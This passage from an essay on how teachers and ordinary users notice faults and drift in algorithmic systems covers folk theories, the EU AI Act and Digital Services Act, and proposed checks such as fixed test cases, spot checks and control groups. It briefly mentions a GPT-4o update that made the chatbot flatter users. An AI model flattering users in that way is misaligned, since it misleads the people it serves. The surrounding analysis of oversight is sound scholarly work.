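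Personalised feeds are harder to audit in this way, because no two users see the same one. In *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems*, Wu and Xian (2024) propose MapMyFeed, a tool that would prompt a user to set a question, use a browser extension to record what a platform showed her and what she clicked, and display her results beside other users' combined results. This record would help users notice slow changes, which are hard to judge from memory. It would not by itself distinguish changes in the platform from changes in the user, and Wu and Xian warn that users may blame the wrong cause. They had not yet tested the tool when they described it.

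### Folk theories and disputed suspicions

Users who test an algorithm need some idea of what to test, which usually comes from a folk theory about how it works. The red-tie theory was wrong, but it was useful because a user could check it in a minute. Folk theories cause more trouble when users can't run the test that would refute them, as with the YouTube viewers who believed that a button did nothing when it actually had a weak effect.

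Yelp, a site where people review local businesses, filters out reviews that its software judges unreliable. From about 2011, business owners suspected that the company was hiding their good reviews to make them buy advertising. Many said these reviews had started to disappear after they turned down a call from Yelp's sales team. Others on the site's forums thought the filter was removing reviews from accounts that looked fake, such as those with no photograph and few friends. Shen and colleagues cite an article that counted nearly 700 complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission. The owners' lawsuits failed for lack of evidence.

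Coincidence alone could have produced many of these stories. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 owners turn down a sales call and that 5% of businesses lose a good review to the filter each month. About 5,000 owners would then lose one in the month after they refuse, even if advertising has no effect on the filter. The owners could still have been right. To find out, someone would have to compare businesses that refused with those that accepted or never got a call, and only Yelp had the records to do that.

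The Apple Card dispute had the same weakness. In November 2019, software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar gaps, and New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. About a year and a half later, the regulator found no illegal discrimination and blamed a badly managed launch. Li and colleagues quote a journalist who replied that the regulator's methods fell far short of modern auditing standards. The tweets could not settle whether the card discriminated, because couples with equal limits, or with a higher limit for the wife, had little reason to post.

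A folk theory can also be wrong about the cause of a real change. Anthropic states in its postmortem that it never lowers Claude's quality because of demand, time of day or server load, which suggests that some users suspected it of doing so. If the company's account is accurate, those whose answers had got worse correctly noticed the decline but misjudged its cause. A user who took the theory seriously might have compared morning answers with evening ones, which would not have led him to a routing fault.

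### The changes that groups catch

Groups of users have been best at noticing changes that are easy to see and reach many people in the same form. The GPT-4o update rolled out within two days, and its effects were visible in single replies that people could copy and post. Twitter's cropping algorithm gave everyone the same preview for the same picture, so strangers could check one another's results.

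When a system changes slowly, users can't detect the change by comparing it with last week's version. If OpenAI had raised the weight of users' ratings a little each month for a year, people would have compared each version with one that was almost as flattering. A change that differs from person to person causes the confusion that Claude's users experienced, and recommender feeds differ for everyone even when nothing is wrong.

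Changes that users welcome may be the hardest for groups to catch. The people in OpenAI's A/B test appear to have liked the new version, and a milder form of the same flattery might have caused no outcry. A tutoring program that marks skills as mastered too early lets students finish sooner and makes their progress look better on the dashboard, so neither students nor teachers have much reason to complain.

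What a group notices also depends on who belongs to it. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, interviewed 23 people and had them keep a diary of harmful algorithmic behaviour for two weeks. The participants submitted 160 reports, covering subjects from race and body type to religion and politics, and their own experience of bias strongly influenced where they looked. The researchers had less trouble than expected recruiting from marginalised groups, but no volunteer described themselves as very conservative, so the diaries may have missed faults that such users would have seen. The researchers also paid $5 for each report up to a limit, so the total is a poor measure of how often people run into such behaviour unprompted.

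Teachers could nevertheless use the Twitter users' method to find some hidden faults. For example, a teacher could check the tutor with the wrong guess rate by logging in as a student and guessing at random on its two-option questions. Within 25 questions she would have about an 86% chance of getting three in a row right, which is enough for the program to mark a skill as mastered even though she had not tried to use it. With the correct guess rate, this would happen far less often. She would not need a class of students for this test, and colleagues at other schools could repeat it, but she would first have to suspect that the guess rate was wrong.

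### Faults that never become cases

These stories do not show whether users are good at catching faults, because researchers and journalists learn of a fault mainly when someone has already caught it. A collection of caught faults would look much the same whether users caught 5% of all faults or 95%. Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and found more by searching news and social media, and they say that their 15 cases are not comprehensive. Li and colleagues chose four cases partly for their high visibility.

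In January 2019, more than a year and a half before Madland's post, a Twitter user noticed that the cropped preview of a news article showed the heads of two men but cut off those of two women. Few people replied, hardly anyone ran a test, and Twitter changed nothing. Shen and colleagues could not say why so few people joined in, although the platform and algorithm were the same as in the famous case. They might never have found this earlier case without the later controversy, which shows how easily such cases can be missed.

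False alarms are also underreported. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts because they had found something wrong, and a company that investigates a wave of complaints and finds nothing has less reason to write about it. Success is also loosely defined. Li and colleagues include the Apple Card among the audits that could be called successful because it led to an investigation, even though that investigation rejected the claim of illegal discrimination.

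A company could use its own records to calculate how often users notice real changes and how often they report changes that didn't happen. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025, and it knows the dates. It could count complaints about a changed personality in the week after each update and in weeks when it had changed nothing, which would give both rates for changes of that size. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know when the unannounced changes took place.

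## Laws and design proposals that rely on lay overseers

Two European Union laws rely on lay overseers. The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some that schools use. The Digital Services Act of 2022 gives users of online platforms some information about recommender systems and some control over them. Neither law gives teachers or viewers access to the algorithms.

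### What the AI Act asks of vendors and schools

The AI Act divides the work between the provider, which is the company that supplies a system, and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it, such as a school. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the oversight measures into the software or specify them for the school to carry out. The amended text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

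- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which is called automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

This list suits sudden faults better than drift. When the tutor with the wrong guess rate marks a skill as mastered after three right answers, the teacher sees no anomaly because she expects that result.

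The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the school's duties. The school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions, and tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. If the school has reason to think normal use may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend the system.

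A school that controls the system's logs must keep them for at least six months. This minimum is shorter than a school year. A school that deletes September's logs in March cannot check in June whether the tutor has become quicker to mark skills as mastered.

Article 26 sets no test of competence. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

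### Which tutoring software counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Media and Learning (2026) quotes the four in education: deciding admissions or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating learning outcomes includes cases where the results "steer the learning process". MATHia's mastery estimate appears to fit that description, since it determines when a student moves on.

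The examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* make this less certain because they emphasize grades more. A learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports help a teacher decide grades is high-risk. A companion that adapts the material and pace for neurodivergent students is not high-risk, provided nobody intends it to grade students or assess their learning. A tutor that only sets practice problems could be classified either way. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may help vendors decide, but they aren't binding, and the Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

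None of these duties binds schools yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. An AI tutor already on the market by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

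An old tutor can come under the Act after a major redesign, but not because its students have changed, even if that change makes its mastery estimates much worse. For systems already covered, the European Commission says in its FAQ that vendors should plan for changes to a system as part of their risk management. A substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

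### What the Digital Services Act gives viewers

Annex III does not list ordinary video feeds, so viewers depend mainly on the Digital Services Act. Under Article 27, a platform's terms and conditions must describe the main parameters of its recommender in plain language. The description must cover the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several versions of the recommender, users must be able to switch between them on the page where the recommendations appear. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version that does not use profiling.

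The Digital Services Act gives auditors, regulators and approved researchers rights to information that a viewer does not have, even if he suspects that his own feed has drifted. Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors the data they need. Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it. It also lets approved researchers obtain internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to public health or to minors.

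Facebook once counted an angry-face reaction five times as much as a like. A user reading a description under Article 27 might learn that reactions affect his feed without learning that number, but an auditor could ask for it.

Each of these provisions is useful only if people have certain abilities.

| Provision | What the person gets | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Information about the system's capacities and limitations | Understand it, and notice when the system no longer fits it |
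| AI Act, Article 14 | Help in staying aware of automation bias | Notice her own over-reliance and resist it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The power to override or stop the system | Decide which outputs are wrong and intervene in time |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Training, authority and support | Decide when a suspicion is serious enough to report |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | A description of the recommender's main parameters | Understand how they shape his own feed |
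| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | A feed without profiling | Notice which feed serves him better, and switch |

A vendor can let people intervene by adding a button, but it is much harder to ensure that they notice when to press it. In the experiment with Civil War photographs, participants couldn't tell when the face-recognition model had changed, even though the researchers asked them after every trial.

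### Whether to keep the duty

Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, argues that duties of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect. He also argues that promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. When such an algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person assigned to oversee it.

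The same could happen with a tutor. Suppose a vendor assures a school that teachers remain in control, and students then fail the state exam because the guess rate was wrong. The vendor could point out that teachers were able to hold students back, even though nothing on their dashboards gave them a reason to do so.

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

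One reply is that his subject is government, where a wrong decision can deprive someone of a benefit or their freedom. A tutor's mistakes are usually smaller and easier to undo, so a school might reasonably accept weaker oversight. A stronger reply is that some faults are visible only to someone who knows the student. The teacher who found that a student who seemed to be abusing hints was colour-blind caught a mistake that the vendor would probably have missed. Abolishing the duty would make teachers less likely to catch such mistakes without making vendors more careful.

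Green's demand for evidence doesn't rule out keeping the duty, because a vendor could test whether teachers can perform it. The vendor could show one group of teachers a replayed lesson in which the tutor uses the wrong guess rate and another group the same lesson with the right rate, then ask everyone to report anything amiss. Suppose 60% report a problem when there is one and 20% when there isn't, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Eighteen teachers in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If the rates were 30% and 20%, the vendor would need about 230 in each group, but oversight that weak would be of little use. Holstein and colleagues have already used replayed lessons to let teachers correct a detector, so such a test looks practical.

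The test would probably overstate how well teachers catch faults, because they would watch more closely during a test than on an ordinary afternoon with a full class. A good result could also give a vendor the kind of legitimacy that Green worries about. Regulators could limit this by making the vendor answerable for any kind of fault that teachers failed to catch in the test. The AI Act leaves room for such a rule, since Article 14 requires that people can oversee systems "effectively" and the Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

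### What effective oversight requires

Sterz, Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs suitable knowledge of the situation, enough causal power over the system and its effects, the self-control to act on her own judgement, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting to reduce the risks.

A person can meet some of these conditions and still fail. A teacher using MATHia can move a student but cannot change the mastery rule. A viewer trying to give up betting videos may know exactly what his feed is doing but lack the self-control to stop watching. If a school rewards teachers for the number of sections their students complete, a teacher may have little desire to find out that the tutor passes students too early.

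The researchers treat moral responsibility as the combination of knowledge, causal power and self-control. On that view, the teacher is not responsible for the effects of the guess rate, because she had no way of knowing about it, and the vendor is wrong to blame her. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same danger, an "illusion of human control" in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

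Their framework turns the conditions into a loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk against the goals of the oversight, decides what to do and intervenes, then monitors the result. They divide monitoring further into three requirements:

- availability, which means that the relevant information reaches her in time;
- detection, which means that she notices it;
- interpretation, which means that she judges correctly what it implies.

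This division helps identify the right remedy. When the guess rate is wrong, monitoring fails at availability because the dashboard doesn't show the rate. Displaying the rate beside the question might help, but training the teacher to concentrate harder would not. The tutors who reviewed the chatbot ALA struggled with interpretation because they had no agreed standard for a good answer.

To intervene, an overseer must also be able, permitted and willing to act, and a suitable action must be feasible in the time available. A teacher who is allowed to suspend an AI tutor may still leave it running because she has no other lesson prepared.

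Gaube and colleagues also define oversight as a deliberate activity that somebody has to assign. A school can assign it to a teacher, but nobody has assigned it to YouTube viewers or trained them for it. By this definition, viewers' clicks on "Not interested" are probably not oversight, which is a reason not to count them as a safeguard for the platform.

The framework comes with a template for recording who monitors what and who can act. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. Such a template can expose gaps in a plan, but it doesn't measure how many faults overseers catch.

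### Notices and fixed test cases

No single measure exposes all four sources of drift: a wrong proxy, changes in the users or their data, users and the system changing each other, and a vendor's update.

A dated notice with before-and-after examples, like the one that would have helped ALA's tutors, reveals updates, and a teacher can read it without technical skill. Platforms in the EU must already tell users about significant changes to their terms, which include the recommender's main parameters. But a platform could give watch time more weight without changing its list of parameters, and might decide it had nothing to announce.

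Evidence from lay users suggests that notices alone are not enough. Regular users of the Civil War photograph site knew about the new model but still gave conflicting accounts of it. Notices can also cause false alarms. For example, a teacher who knows that the tutor changed on Monday may blame the update for any problem on Tuesday.

Fixed test cases would give her stronger evidence. A group of teachers could write the answers of 20 imaginary students, such as one who guesses at two-option questions and one who knows the material but makes careless slips. After every update, they would feed the same answers to the tutor and record when it declared each skill mastered. MATHia's calculation gives the same result for the same answers and parameters, so any difference would come from a change in the software. A chatbot's replies vary, so the teachers would have to repeat each question. To have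 an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30% in the share of replies that explain too much, they would need about 33 replies from each version.

Writing the cases takes knowledge of algebra and of students' habits, which teachers have. The cases could expose a fault present from the start if the teachers wrote down what they expected before seeing the result. They would not reveal that real students had changed, since the imaginary students in them stay the same. Teachers should keep some cases private so that the vendor cannot tune the software to pass them.

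The trial of IndieLabel, a tool for auditing toxicity scores, comes close to testing this method with lay users. The users found real problems but did only one audit, so the trial does not show whether people would keep auditing after ten updates.

### Random spot checks

Spot checks measure what the system achieves with real people. With a tutoring system, the teacher would give her own tests, described earlier, to randomly chosen "mastered" students. The results can reveal a problem caused by an update, a change in the students or a proxy that was wrong from the start, provided the problem affects what students know. She won't be able to tell from the results which of these caused it.

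The check needs expertise in the subject and enough students. Detecting the small rise in false mastery considered earlier takes 822 checks. One teacher could not realistically make that many, but 28 teachers with 30 students each could make them in one lesson. The checks would probably have to cover more than 28 classes, because students in the same class tend to resemble one another. Article 14 of the AI Act allows a vendor to specify measures for schools to carry out, so a vendor could organise the checks.

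ALA's tutors and two of the Dutch teachers were willing to check a system's decisions, but neither study measured how many faults they would find in a random sample.

The equivalent for a recommender is to ask a viewer about one randomly chosen video from the past week and, unlike YouTube with its star ratings, withhold the answers from the recommender. Even then, a viewer whose tastes had shifted might approve of everything he saw.

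### A comparison group without adaptation

Detecting that kind of shift requires people whom the recommender has not influenced. A platform could give a small, randomly chosen share of new users a feed that does not adapt to them, then offer both groups the same varied list of videos a year later. If the groups chose differently, the recommender would be the likely cause. This comparison is the most promising way to detect drift that comes from users and systems changing each other. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations for a similar purpose in their simulations.

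A tutoring company could compare its adaptive program with a fixed sequence of problems. If the adaptive group's advantage on an independent test shrank over several years, the adaptation would be helping less, whatever the cause. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 310 students in each group, and more if the company assigned whole classes instead of individual students. Students in the fixed group might learn less, so the company would have to justify the experiment to parents.

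Few lay overseers could run such a comparison, but they can take part in one. Mozilla's volunteers did something similar, although they all kept their adaptive feeds. The feed without profiling that Article 38 requires is not a substitute, because people who choose it are likely to differ from those who don't. A single viewer could still switch between the two feeds and look for differences, as long as the alternative contains enough to compare. YouTube's homepage, for example, is empty for viewers without a watch history.

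### Reversible overrides with visible effects

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines an intervention as a temporary change that a person makes to an automated process. An interface designed for intervention shows the relevant part of the process, suggests possible steps, and makes it easy to start, end or revise them. After the intervention, the automation resumes, and the person can see that it has.

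Herrmann distinguishes interventions by how much thought they require. A user can reject a decision, modify it, or temporarily change the data or thresholds behind it. The user can also experiment. In one example, software predicts that a pump is about to fail. The operator raises the warning threshold, then checks whether past warnings that proved correct would still have appeared.

A teacher could do the same with a tutor that let her change the mastery threshold for a week. In the earlier example, raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 would make students answer four questions correctly in a row instead of three. With the true guess rate of 0.5, the share of students meeting the threshold who had not learned the skill would fall from about 19% to about 10%. She still would not know what had caused the problem. If the screen also listed the students whom the new threshold held back, she could test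 them and might find that the old threshold had been too easy.

A teacher can therefore use such overrides to expose wrong parameters and poor proxies, relying mainly on her knowledge of her students. Overrides are less suited to detecting slow changes, because a week's experiment compares two settings of the same system. Herrmann adds that if people have to intervene repeatedly, it would be better to reconfigure or replace the system. By that standard, Texas schools were right to ask for customised algebra courses in a year when teachers ended 14% of sections themselves.

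The audits of TikTok and YouTube show why the effects need to be visible, since buttons that had measurable effects often seemed useless to the people who pressed them. A platform could tell a viewer that cooking videos have fallen from 30% of his feed to 5%, and that they would have fallen to 16% if he had just skipped them without pressing the button. The platform would need copied accounts or a control group to calculate the 16% figure, and an independent auditor would have to check it because the company would be reporting on its own product.

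### A route to experts

A teacher can rarely fix the cause of a fault. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, an overseer who finds a problem she can't solve passes it to the people who maintain the system. A separate layer of compliance staff enforces laws and contracts, and could require the vendor to act. A school district could create a compliance post to serve all its schools.

A reporting route like this does not reveal drift by itself, but it makes imperfect reports far more useful. In the earlier invented case of 1,000 decisions, an engineer who examined all 114 of the teacher's reports would find 16 of the 20 faults, compared with about two if he examined 114 decisions at random. Reports that are mostly wrong can therefore be worth reading, as long as someone with access to the system has time to check them. The engineer could also notice that three schools had made the same complaint.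 The teacher needs only to describe what happened and attach the student's work.

Two of the field studies tested something like this. It worked for the teachers who helped correct Lumilo's alerts with the researchers in the room, but ALA's tutors doubted that anyone was using their feedback. Article 26 of the AI Act could frustrate teachers in the same way, since it requires a school to report certain risks to the vendor but gives the teacher no right to an answer. If the vendor told each teacher what its engineers had found, she would have a reason to keep reporting and could learn how often she was right.
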